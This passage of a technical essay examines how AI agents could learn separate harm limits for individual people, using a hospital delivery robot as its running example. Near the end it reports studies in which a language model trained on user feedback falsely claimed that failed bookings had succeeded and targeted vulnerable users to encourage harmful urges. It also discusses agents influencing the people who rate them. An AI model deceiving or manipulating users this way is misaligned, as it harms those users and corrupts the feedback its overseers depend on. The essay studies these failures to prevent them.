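Incomplete coverage is another problem. Yang and Sibai point out that if experts avoid some safe states for reasons of their own, the algorithm may learn that those states are unsafe. A preference for few constraints tends to leave such states open. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the gap in coverage by choosing the start and end of the next demonstration to remove as much uncertainty as possible. On the ward, the method might have the porter go from H to J instead of waiting for someone to need linen there.

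Coverage can also be inadequate when the hospital records many trips but omits a relevant variable from the state. On nights when Ana's bed is empty, the porter goes straight through A. If the recordings don't include whether the bed is occupied, those trips look like violations, and Scobee and Sastry's algorithm will infer that A was never off limits.

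## Inferring separate constraints for separate people

The porter's recordings show what he avoids, but a cost function for Ana has to measure what harms her. As an illustration, suppose he acts as if every action carried a penalty of

b(s,a) = Σ w_i c_i(s,a) + u(s,a)

where w_i is the weight he gives to person i's harm, and u covers reasons of his own, such as a sore back. At best, his behaviour reveals b. If w_Ana is zero, b contains nothing about Ana, and a method that learns from him will treat harm to her as costless, however many trips the hospital records.

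In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) have the designer list the features that belong to the task, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. Their algorithm explains as much of the demonstrator's behaviour as it can with those features and treats the rest as the constraint. In simulated tasks such as carrying an object without tilting it more than 15°, its success rates in new situations were up to 72% higher than those of the next best method. For the porter, however, the rest would be all of b, including the sore back.

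A learned penalty has the same limitation. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) want agents to copy how people weigh collective norms against their own aims, for instance when they break a speed limit in an emergency. If the porter passes Ana's bed only when he is more than ten minutes late, a penalty learned from him measures how much he values her sleep, which may be far less than she does.

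Recordings of several demonstrators provide more information than recordings of one. The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes demonstrators who share a constraint but have different aims, those who follow different constraints, and those who act at the same time. In each case, the constraint describes how the demonstrators behave, but someone still has to work out whom it protects.

### One constraint for each type of demonstrator

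Suppose a careful porter avoids Ana's bed and a hurried one doesn't, and nobody noted who made which trip. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, present a method, MMICRL, that sorts the trips and learns a constraint for each type of demonstrator. It repeats four steps:

1. Run an agent for each type and estimate how often it takes each action in each state.
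2. Assign every recorded trip to the type that makes it most likely.
3. Update each type's constraint by comparing its recorded trips with its agent's, as in ordinary ICRL.
4. Retrain each agent under its new constraint, with a bonus for behaving like its own type and unlike the others.

The sorting uses whole trips because the two porters behave alike in most of the building. The sorting relies on a theorem that different policies can't produce the same frequencies of states and actions. It couldn't distinguish porters who follow different rules but behave identically, so Qiao and colleagues assume that no two types of porter share a policy.

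MMICRL was tested on four simulated robots. For each robot, one type of agent had to avoid going too far backwards and the other too far forwards. The table shows how often the trained agents of each type broke their constraint.

| Robot | One constraint for both types | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Ant | 0%, 67% | 0%, 0% |
| Swimmer | 79%, 100% | 55%, 28% |
| Walker | 100%, 100% | 31%, 25% |

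Separate constraints clearly helped, but violations remained common on the last two robots. The method also recovered when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the trajectories in the first round.

A further test used recorded highway traffic, with one type of driver keeping at least 20 metres from other cars and the other at least 40. The trained agents mostly kept the right distances. But the required distance depends on the type of driver keeping it, not on how easily the people in other cars could be hurt. Qiao and colleagues, for example, say that trucks and cars should follow different distance rules, presumably because a truck takes longer to stop.

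In the hospital, MMICRL would return one constraint that forbids the spot by Ana's bed and another that allows it. The hospital would have to decide which one the robot should follow. Obeying both is the cautious choice, but it can make the task impossible. In the half-cheetah test, one type had to stay above −3 and the other below 3, so an agent that obeyed both would have to stay between −3 and 3.

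### A shared constraint and private preferences

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents MOCI, a method that attributes differences between demonstrators to their preferences and infers one set of forbidden places that they all respect. In each round, it estimates how likely each trip is to have come from each type of demonstrator, then adjusts each type's preferences to fit its likely trips. It then adds forbidden places one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does, but evaluates each by the fit across all types.

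The test used 20 unlabelled trips across a small grid. One type of demonstrator liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden and learned each type's favorite terrain, but it also marked as forbidden some harmless squares that nobody had visited. Its mean squared error in locating the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator.

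Separating the types seems to explain little of this advantage. MOCI's average error was 0.027 over 50 runs with only one type, and 0.023 with two types. Most of the improvement probably comes from learning the demonstrators' preferences at all, since at least one of the earlier methods takes the reward as given.

The bigger problem for harm limits is that MOCI can't forbid the spot by Ana's bed if the hurried porter passes it even once. It then treats the careful porter's detours as a personal preference, like a fondness for grass, which a robot with other preferences could ignore. MMICRL could keep the prohibition, but only for the careful porter's type. MOCI also requires the designer to choose the number of types in advance.

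### Demonstrators who act together

MMICRL and MOCI both learn from one demonstrator at a time and treat anyone else as part of the environment. *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) studies demonstrators who act at the same time and cooperate, like two porters in a narrow corridor. Each demonstrator has a cost function, but the constraint limits the sum of their costs to zero. Since costs are never negative, this forbids anything that any of the cost functions assigns a positive cost.

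The method therefore learns the combined set of forbidden situations, as Liu and Zhu point out. If the porters avoid colliding, the cost of a collision could belong to either porter's function or to both, and the same behaviour would be forbidden whatever the size of that cost. The method can't supply separate limits above zero for the two porters, let alone for a patient they pass.

The method does find the combined set fairly well. In one test, three simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid while avoiding obstacles and each other. Four learners each held 10 to 40 recordings and exchanged estimates without sharing the recordings, which might suit hospital wards that must keep footage private. They inferred no false constraints and missed 18% of the real ones, including some that ruled out moves the agents would rarely have made anyway. In another test, people steered pairs of simulated drones.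 After learning from nine pairs of flights, the system got the drones to their targets without a collision 97% of the time.

Newer work uses game theory to model people who share a space but have their own aims. Their paths form a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own path. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, look for constraints that would make the recorded paths a local equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by slightly changing only their own path. They prove that, given their assumptions, the method is correct whenever it classes something as safe or unsafe, though it can leave other cases undecided. Such a constraint might be a minimum distance between two people, which belongs to the pair.

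Even a perfect recording of an equilibrium may not show whether people are following a rule or their own preferences. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) considers agents with a shared linear constraint that keeps them from colliding. Their equilibrium is also an equilibrium of a game without the constraint, in which each agent's cost has an extra term equal to the multiplier times the constraint's coefficients. If Ben and Chloe always keep a metre apart, they may both be obeying a hospital rule, or each may dislike being close to the other. The hospital would learn about their individual costs only in the second case.

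### Harm to Ana, to Ben or to both?

The same ambiguity arises when one porter's detour could protect two people. In an example with invented numbers, a spot in the corridor is next to both Ana's bed and Ben's desk. The porter earns a reward of 10 for going through it and 8 for going around it. He is careful, has no reasons of his own to avoid the spot, and gives everyone's harm a weight of 1. When Ana and Ben are both there, he always goes around, so the total harm from going through must be at least 2.

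| Explanation | c_Ana | c_Ben | Total harm | Would a limit of 2 for each person allow the spot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana is harmed | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Only Ben is harmed | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Both are harmed a little | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Both are harmed a lot | 3 | 3 | 6 | No |

All four explanations fit every trip, so c_Ana and c_Ben are not identifiable, and more trips of the same kind wouldn't change that. The choice of explanation affects what the robot does. In the third row, it may go through a spot that the porter always avoids, because his decision depends on the total cost while the limits apply to each person separately.

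*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method that can learn only one constraint, and identifies this kind of ambiguity as the obstacle to learning several constraints along with the reward. The ambiguity arises in the corridor even though the reward is known.

Trips when only one of them is there can settle the question. The porter goes around whenever the harm is more than 2.

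| Who is there | If only Ana is harmed | If only Ben is harmed | If both are harmed a little | If both are harmed a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | Around | Through | Through | Around |
| Ben alone | Through | Around | Through | Around |
| Nobody | Through | Through | Through | Through |

Each column is different, so a few trips of each kind would be enough to identify one explanation, provided the recordings include who was present. If the porter goes around even when nobody is there, he must have a reason of his own. These trips show only whether each person's cost is above or below 2, and a more precise estimate would require trips with longer and shorter detours.

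The test also assumes that harm to Ana doesn't depend on whether Ben is there. Suppose Ben always greets the passing porter, and their conversation wakes Ana. The porter would then go through when either Ana or Ben is alone and around when both are there, as if each were harmed a little. But all the harm would fall on Ana, and it could be well over her limit. Time of day can cause a similar error if Ana is alone mostly at night, when noise bothers her more.

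### If the porter is avoiding complaints

Now suppose going through the spot does 3 units of harm each to Ana and Ben, but the porter doesn't care about either of them. He goes around only because Ana, unlike Ben, complains when he disturbs her, and he would give up 3 units of reward to avoid her complaints.

The porter now goes around the spot when Ana is there and through it when Ben is there alone, which matches the column in which only Ana is harmed. The hospital would therefore set Ben's cost to zero, which has the same effect as leaving him off the list. Whenever Ben was there without Ana, the robot would go through the spot and do him 3 units of harm, which is over the limit of 2.

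Ana's number is unreliable too. The porter would behave the same way if the harm to her were 0.5, or 10, as long as she complained just as much. Trips with only one person present can't separate her harm from her complaints, because her absence removes both. Recording his trips on a night when she is sedated wouldn't help if the harm is lost sleep, since the trolley then neither wakes her nor prompts a complaint.

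Comparing patients could help show why the porter takes detours. If he goes around the beds of patients who complain but past the beds of equally light sleepers who don't, his detours are evidence of who complains rather than who sleeps lightly. Learning one cost function for all patients from these trips could make things worse. If the method never forbids what a demonstrator has done, one trip past a patient who doesn't complain could lead it to allow the same route for every patient. Asking the patients directly would avoid this, though some may be as reluctant to answer as they were to complain.

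### Evidence from the people affected

Ben's behaviour is better evidence about him than the porter's path. If Ben moves his chair whenever the trolley approaches, the porter can go straight through without touching him. The path then suggests that Ben needs no protection, even though his movements suggest that he does.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, found a similar effect with pairs of simulated robots carrying an object together. One robot had a hidden limitation, such as a joint that could move only slowly, and its partner could compensate for it. Their method calculates how likely both robots' actions would be under each possible limitation. With two fixed robot arms and eight demonstrations, the error in the inferred limitation was 0.019 when the method used both robots' actions and 0.043 when it used only the limited robot's. In the simplest setting,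 the partner's actions helped only with one or two demonstrations. The tests favour the method because the demonstrations came from the same model of behaviour that it assumes. The method infers what a robot can do, which is different from what harms a person.

An agent can infer how much someone minds something by watching what they give up to avoid it. If stepping aside takes Chloe 1 unit of effort and she does it, she must expect the robot to do her more than 1 unit of harm otherwise. This evidence is in her own units and doesn't depend on how much a porter cares about her. Sometimes people act for someone else's benefit, though. If Ben closes Ana's door before the trolley comes, he is acting as a demonstrator, and his behaviour shows how much weight he gives to her sleep.

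*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns another party's reward function while interacting with them. The agent acts, observes how the other party responds, and fits a reward function that would make those responses likely. It then adjusts its own behaviour and repeats the process. Earlier methods of this kind assumed that the two parties had either the same aims or exactly opposite ones. This method allows any combination of aims, such as when a car and a pedestrian need to cross the same junction in different directions. It could help a hospital estimate the value functions that Alamdari and colleagues need to measure harm as lost prospects.

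But the fitted reward covers everything the pedestrian wants, including where they are going, so the designer still has to choose a baseline and work out the harm. The agent also uses what it learns to increase its own reward. A hospital robot rewarded only for speed could learn that visitors jump out of its way, and then drive straight at them. Chloe's cost therefore has to include the effort of jumping aside, even if the robot never touches her.

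Her early reactions may also be misleading because she is still learning about the robot. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (2025) notes that most methods learn from an expert whose behaviour is already settled, and studies agents that infer each other's costs at the same time. Chloe might jump back on the robot's first day even though it was going to stop, and hardly move a month later, although being hit would hurt just as much.

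A more serious problem is that some people can't get out of the way. Suppose the robot passing close by would do 3 units of harm to each of these people:

| Person | Effort needed to avoid the robot | Response | What this shows about the harm | What the robot infers if it assumes avoiding it takes 1 unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe, walking | 1 | Steps aside | More than 1 | More than 1 |
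| Ben, in the middle of a task | 4 | Stays | Less than 4 | Less than 1 |
| Ana, unable to get up | Impossible | Stays | Nothing | Less than 1 |

In the last column, Chloe appears the most easily harmed, although all three would suffer equally. A robot that relied on these estimates would keep away from Chloe, who can step aside, and pass close to Ana, who can't. To avoid this, the designer has to model what each person can do and treat Ana's stillness as missing data. She may protect herself in other ways, such as wearing earplugs or asking Ben to close the door, and those actions would count as evidence.

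People also can't avoid a harm they don't know about. If the trolley's wheels carry an infection into Ana's room and nobody knows, she won't ask anyone to close the door, Ben won't move his chair, and even the careful porter will go straight in.

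## Errors in measuring a person's harm

Suppose the hospital has listed everyone and chosen a sensible baseline, but someone records Ana's cost on Route 1 as 2 when it is really 4.

| | Reward | Recorded cost to Ana | True cost to Ana | Ana's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Route 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Route 1 has a cost of 0 for Ben and Chloe, so by these numbers it keeps everyone within their limits. The robot always takes it, because it earns 10 instead of 8, and Ana suffers twice the harm her limit allows. Leaving her off the list had the same effect, but this mistake is harder to spot because the hospital's records include Ana, with a cost of 2 on every delivery, which is within her limit of 2.

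Recording her cost on Route 2 as 3 would get noticed sooner, as a phantom patient would, because the robot would stand still.

### Noise, bias and the wrong quantity

The right way to correct the 2 depends on its cause. Ana's answers may vary randomly, in which case averaging more of them reduces the error. If her answers follow a normal distribution around 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a single answer is 2 or below about 16% of the time. The average of 16 answers has a standard deviation of 2/√16 = 0.5, so it is 2 or below about three times in 100,000.

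Collecting more answers does not reduce a consistent bias. If a nurse answers for Ana and always scores her harm 2 too low, the average will be 2 too low after 16 answers and after 1,600. The hospital can correct this by asking Ana to score some of the same deliveries and adding the average difference to the nurse's scores.

No such correction works if the hospital has measured the wrong thing. Suppose it counts how often Ana presses her call button and treats the count as her harm. A patient too ill to reach the button presses it less, so the count can fall while the harm rises. Raters can also measure the wrong thing by accident. In *Just a strange pic*, some image raters counted distorted faces as harm, although the instructions didn't mention image quality.

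### How far raters disagree

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues collected the ratings behind that study for *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). They recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person saw about 50 images with the prompts that produced them, and scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The dataset, DIVE, has 31,980 responses on 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Agreement between raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

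That figure overstates ordinary disagreement, because the researchers favoured pairs that had already divided an earlier set of raters. Some of the disagreement was related to raters' race and gender. For harm to themselves, Black raters had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score than White raters, and women had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher score than men. These differences are small, since 0.5 would mean no difference. For harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52.

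The companion study gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

The ethnic groups differ by at most 0.39 when they score harm to themselves and by at most 0.20 when they score harm to others. A hospital that asked people to rate harm on others' behalf would therefore miss about half of the difference between groups. For most groups, these ratings would err towards caution, since people's guesses about others are generally higher than any group's scores for themselves. But White raters' guess about others (1.04) is slightly below Black raters' score for themselves (1.09). The question asked about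 others in general, so it didn't directly test how well one group can rate harm for another.

The researchers tested whether women and non-White raters reported more harm to themselves because more of the harmful images depicted people like them. They removed the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs from the comparison of women with men, and the 200 pairs about race and nationality from the comparison of non-White with White raters. The differences in reported harm hardly changed.

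### What a score of 3 means

Separate limits can work even when people give different numbers to the same suffering. But Ana's 3 must be worse than her 2, and not everyone uses a scale that consistently.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tested this on DIVE. Nobody can observe the true severity of an image, so they compared each group's scores with a reference set of images judged safe or unsafe. They checked whether images with higher scores were more likely to be judged unsafe in the reference set, and whether the scores separated unsafe images from safe ones.

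Which groups did worst depended on the reference. When it came from trained raters following written guidelines, higher scores from Latinx and East Asian groups were the least reliable sign of greater severity, although these groups separated unsafe from safe images about as well as everyone else. When it came from the rest of the crowd, Black groups did worst both at tracking severity and at separating unsafe from safe images. These groups did not stand out when compared with the trained raters, so their idea of severity probably differs from the crowd's.

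A hospital could easily make a similar mistake by keeping only the patients whose ratings agreed with those of other patients. It would then discard the people whose harm was unusual, who most need their own cost function. Mishra and colleagues recommend inspecting what such a group rated high and low before deciding whether to include it in training, and they warn against simply optimising for the crowd's judgement.

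### Whether demographics can stand in for a person

Since Chloe will probably never rate anything, the hospital might try to predict her cost function from her age, sex and background, but the evidence for doing that is weak.

In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' traits, including their demographics, politics, values and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the traits were allowed to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The comparison slightly favors the prompt features, because most of the variation was between prompts, which raters' traits can't explain.

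*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) avoids that problem by examining only the variation due to differences between raters. Across eight datasets, accounting for demographics reduced this variation by about 5% on average, as did accounting for the rater's cultural region. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that uses demographics to predict each person's rating. It outperformed the models it was compared with for every demographic group on a large dataset about toxic comments, where age in particular predicted the ratings. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographics were weak predictors, a fine-tuned language model did better.

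A person's own answers are more useful. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a hundred of someone's ratings, its predictions for that person's other ratings were off by 19.6 points on average. With the average ratings instead, the error was 25.4, hardly better than with no ratings (26.3). Even the smallest of these errors is large. If Ana's costs ran from 0 to 10, an error of 20 points in 100 would equal 2, which was enough to open Route 1.

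Group membership still matters for checking who is missing from a pool of raters. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that without raters from the relevant cultures, developers would wrongly label as safe roughly 10% of the items in the study. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews, with five responses per image. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters as groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that a pool without that group would probably have passed. These findings are compatible with the 5% figure if a group agrees with everyone else about most images and differs sharply on a few.

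### What averaging does to a minority's harm

Suppose Route 1 has a cost of 4 for light sleepers and 1 for everyone else, and the hospital uses everyone's answers to set a single cost for all patients. If a fraction q of patients are light sleepers, the average cost is 1 + 3q.

| Light sleepers | Average cost | Median cost | Light sleepers' true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1 | 4 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1 | 4 |
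| 40% | 2.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |

Route 1's average stays within the limit of 2 unless light sleepers make up more than a third of the ward. Light sleepers don't affect the median until they outnumber the other patients. Asking more patients makes both figures more precise but doesn't bring either closer to Ana's 4.

Averaging sixteen answers from Ana is different from averaging across people, because her answers are all about the same harm. A single table of ratings from many people contains both real differences in harm between people and errors in their answers, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two.

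### The case that some disagreement is noise

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have become too quick to treat disagreement as a difference in values. It cites a 1964 study in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times, which suggests that many had no opinion to report. People also make up preferences on the spot, so a change of wording can change the answer. The paper argues that researchers should check whether a person has a stable preference before fitting a model to them.

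In the PluriHarms ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. If the inconsistency had been random, with no lean toward higher or lower ratings, removing those raters should have moved the averages much less.

The proposed test for noise is to ask each person again, either by repeating the question later or by changing the wording or order. If Ana scores a delivery 4, 4, 3 and 4 while Ben scores it 1, 1, 2 and 1, they really differ. If each person's scores vary between 0 and 5, a model fitted to either person mostly fits noise. The differences between groups in DIVE can't be noise alone, but its agreement score of 0.24 doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

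I would accept the objection as a reason to repeat questions, but not to average across patients. The 18.6% shows that the verdict depends on whom the researchers keep, but not which verdict is right. Consistency is also an imperfect test of sincerity. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" will pass it. A patient whose pain changes from night to night may fail it even though every answer is true, and if the hospital drops her, other people's answers will determine her cost. It would be safer to keep her answers and leave a wider margin below her limit. Repeating questions also takes longer. Asking Ana each of her 50 comparisons twice would take twelve minutes instead of six.

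### Health spending as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard example of a number that measured the wrong thing. The paper examined software used in American hospitals to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted how much each patient would cost the health system in the following year.

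The software predicted medical spending well for both Black and White patients. But Black patients had about $1,800 a year less in medical spending than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

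The researchers told the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then had the software predict a combination of health and spending, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, about the findings.

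The error was in the choice of what to predict, so better prediction would not have helped. A hospital that estimated its patients' harm from complaints would have the same problem. The fix is to check the stand-in against a more direct measure, separately for each group, and to change it if people with the same score suffer more in one group than in another. This requires a more direct measure for at least some patients, and even those measures are incomplete. For example, a count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses.

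### Harm that shows only later

Asking the affected person avoids some of these problems but introduces others, such as that the person may answer before knowing the full harm. If the hospital asks Ana about a delivery as the trolley leaves, she can't yet know whether she will get back to sleep.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much a later rating can differ from an immediate one. Two hundred people shopped with the help of chatbots and rated them after deciding whether to buy, then again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. One chatbot had been trained with immediate ratings and the other with ratings given after a simulated outcome.

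| Training used | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True benefit | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The first ratings do not show that one chatbot is much worse than the other. The worse chatbot had learned to make products sound better than they were, for instance by claiming that a television had a resolution it lacked.

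In this method, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome after each conversation. The rater sees that outcome before giving a score, so the rater doesn't have to predict it. Giving customers false hopes doesn't raise the chatbot's score, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told them. In these experiments, another language model supplied the training ratings, but real people tested the result.

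For the hospital, the simplest version is to ask Ana in the morning. The robot then learns more slowly, and by morning she may not know whether the trolley, a nurse or her own pain kept her awake. Simulating the night would avoid the wait, but the hospital would need a good model of how Ana sleeps. Simulating whether a television has the right resolution is much easier. Some harms, such as an infection, may not show for days, so asking in the morning can miss them.

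### Exaggerating to tighten a limit

Ben might report more harm than he suffers to keep the robot away from his desk. Because each person has a separate limit, his report alone can rule out a route. His true cost on Route 2 is 2, exactly his limit, so reporting 2.1 is enough to rule that route out.

His exaggeration can harm an honest person. If he reports 5, the effect is the same as that of the phantom patient on the bed chart. A robot that falls back on the route with the smallest overshoot takes Route 1 and disturbs Ana, although Route 2 would actually have kept all three people within their limits.

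*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem for systems that try to maximise the total welfare of k people who give feedback. It shows that under an existing method, a single person who misreports can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that any method under which no one gains by lying may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses a classic theorem that such a voting rule must either always obey the same voter or always choose between the same two options. These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't measure how often people exaggerate.

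One partial remedy is to estimate how much each person cares about each feature of the outcome and take the median across people, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If Chloe, Ben and Ana report costs of 1, 2 and 4 for the same noise, the median is 2. If Ana reports 40 instead, the median is still 2, but the average rises from 2.3 to 14.3. Under some further assumptions, people have little to gain by misreporting, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and answers grow.

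But if Ana's report of 4 is accurate, taking the median replaces it with 2, which is the error described at the start of this section. A rule that ignores extreme reports can't distinguish a person who exaggerates from one who suffers more than the others. Such a rule is better suited to setting a shared cost function than to setting Ana's own.

Other remedies have a similar drawback. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers rules such as choosing one participant at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because a person's report matters only if they are chosen, and then it alone decides the outcome. In the hospital, though, each draw would ignore two of the three people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payments that can encourage honest answers even when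 nobody can check them. Some of these schemes pay people for agreeing with each other, which would penalise Ana for being unusual. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments often impractical.

The hospital may do better to check a sample of reports against something it can measure, such as how long Ana was awake. This reduces her privacy, and sleep is only a proxy for what bothers her.

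### Agents that influence the people who report

The agent itself causes the last error. If c_Ana is based on Ana's reports, anything that makes her report less harm also lowers the robot's penalty in training. Quieter wheels, a soothing apology, or passing her bed when she is too drowsy to answer would each have this effect.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how readily a language model finds such shortcuts. They further trained a small model that already had ordinary safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking system failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist, and users described harmful urges to it. Even when only 2% of users would reward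 encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else proper advice.

This targeting is a particular worry for per-person cost functions. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A robot that learns Ana's cost function from her answers has information about the person judging it, so it could learn to change her answers in particular.

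The users in those experiments were simulated, but later studies of real people suggest the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with an AI model that had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

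Williams and colleagues tried two obvious fixes, and neither worked well. Mixing in standard safety data changed little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. The trained models also scored about as well as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

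Warning the person seems more promising. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested a display that points out an AI's manipulative tactics during the conversation. In a study of 488 people taking advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, those who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78% less than those who didn't. They also judged the AI less ethical and less reliable. This AI deserved that judgement, but a mistaken warning about an honest robot could push Ana's reports too high. The display also needs a system that can recognise the tactics, and a trolley that manipulates through timing produces no speech for such a system to analyse.

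The hospital can also keep the robot from interfering with the reports. A nurse could collect them at fixed times, and the engineers could hold them back from training until someone had compared them with other evidence, such as whether Ana slept. The robot would then take longer to correct a real mistake, and Ana would be harmed in the meantime.

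## How errors in the costs weaken the limits

A single wrong number for Ana's cost can lead the agent to break her limit in one delivery. Errors too small to notice can also add up over many decisions until the agent breaks it.

### From a small error to a broken limit

Suppose a learned cost function ĉ_i is off by at most e in every state and for every action. Whatever the policy, step t then adds at most γ^t e to the error in person i's expected total, so the error in the total is at most

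e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1. If the model puts Ana's expected total at 2, the true figure could be 3. To be sure of respecting her limit of 2, the hospital has to hold the estimated total to 1. (Without discounting, the bound for a run of T steps is T × e.)

Tightening the limits is a standard precaution. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) avoids violations by restricting the agent to policies that look safe even under pessimistic estimates. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (2021) builds a small margin into the constraint for the same purpose. But tighter limits leave fewer policies to choose from. If the hospital tightened all three limits in the delivery example from 2 to 1, the robot would have no permitted route, even if it could choose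 between routes at random, because Route 1 costs Ana 4 and Route 2 costs Ben 2.

The bound is often too cautious, because it allows for a model that is wrong by the full e, in the same direction, at every step. Liu and colleagues write the constraint in terms of how often the policy visits each state-action pair. In that form, the error in the total is the average error across pairs, weighted by how often the robot visits each one, divided by 1 − γ, so errors in pairs it never visits don't count. If the robot spends 5% of its discounted time near Ana and the model is exactly right everywhere else, the total is off by at most 0.05, and a limit of 1.95 is tight enough.

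But the hospital can't replace the largest error with the average one. A model with an average error of 0.01 on recorded deliveries could be off by 1 in a corridor with no recordings, and training might send the robot there. The worst-case bound holds for every policy, including untried ones.

For a person missing from the list, tightening does nothing, because they have no limit to tighten.

### Why optimisation makes errors worse

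Training searches for high-reward policies whose estimated costs are within the limits. A policy can meet the limits because it does little harm or because the cost model underestimates its harm, and the search cannot distinguish between these cases.

Suppose ten policies each have a true cost to Ana of 2.5, above her limit of 2, and the cost estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. A policy looks acceptable if its error is −0.5 or lower, which happens 31% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten looks acceptable is therefore 1 − 0.69^10, or about 97.5%. If an eleventh policy is harmless but earns less reward than the other ten, the agent will nearly always choose one of those ten instead.

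| Policies considered | Chance that at least one looks acceptable | Lowest estimated cost, on average | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
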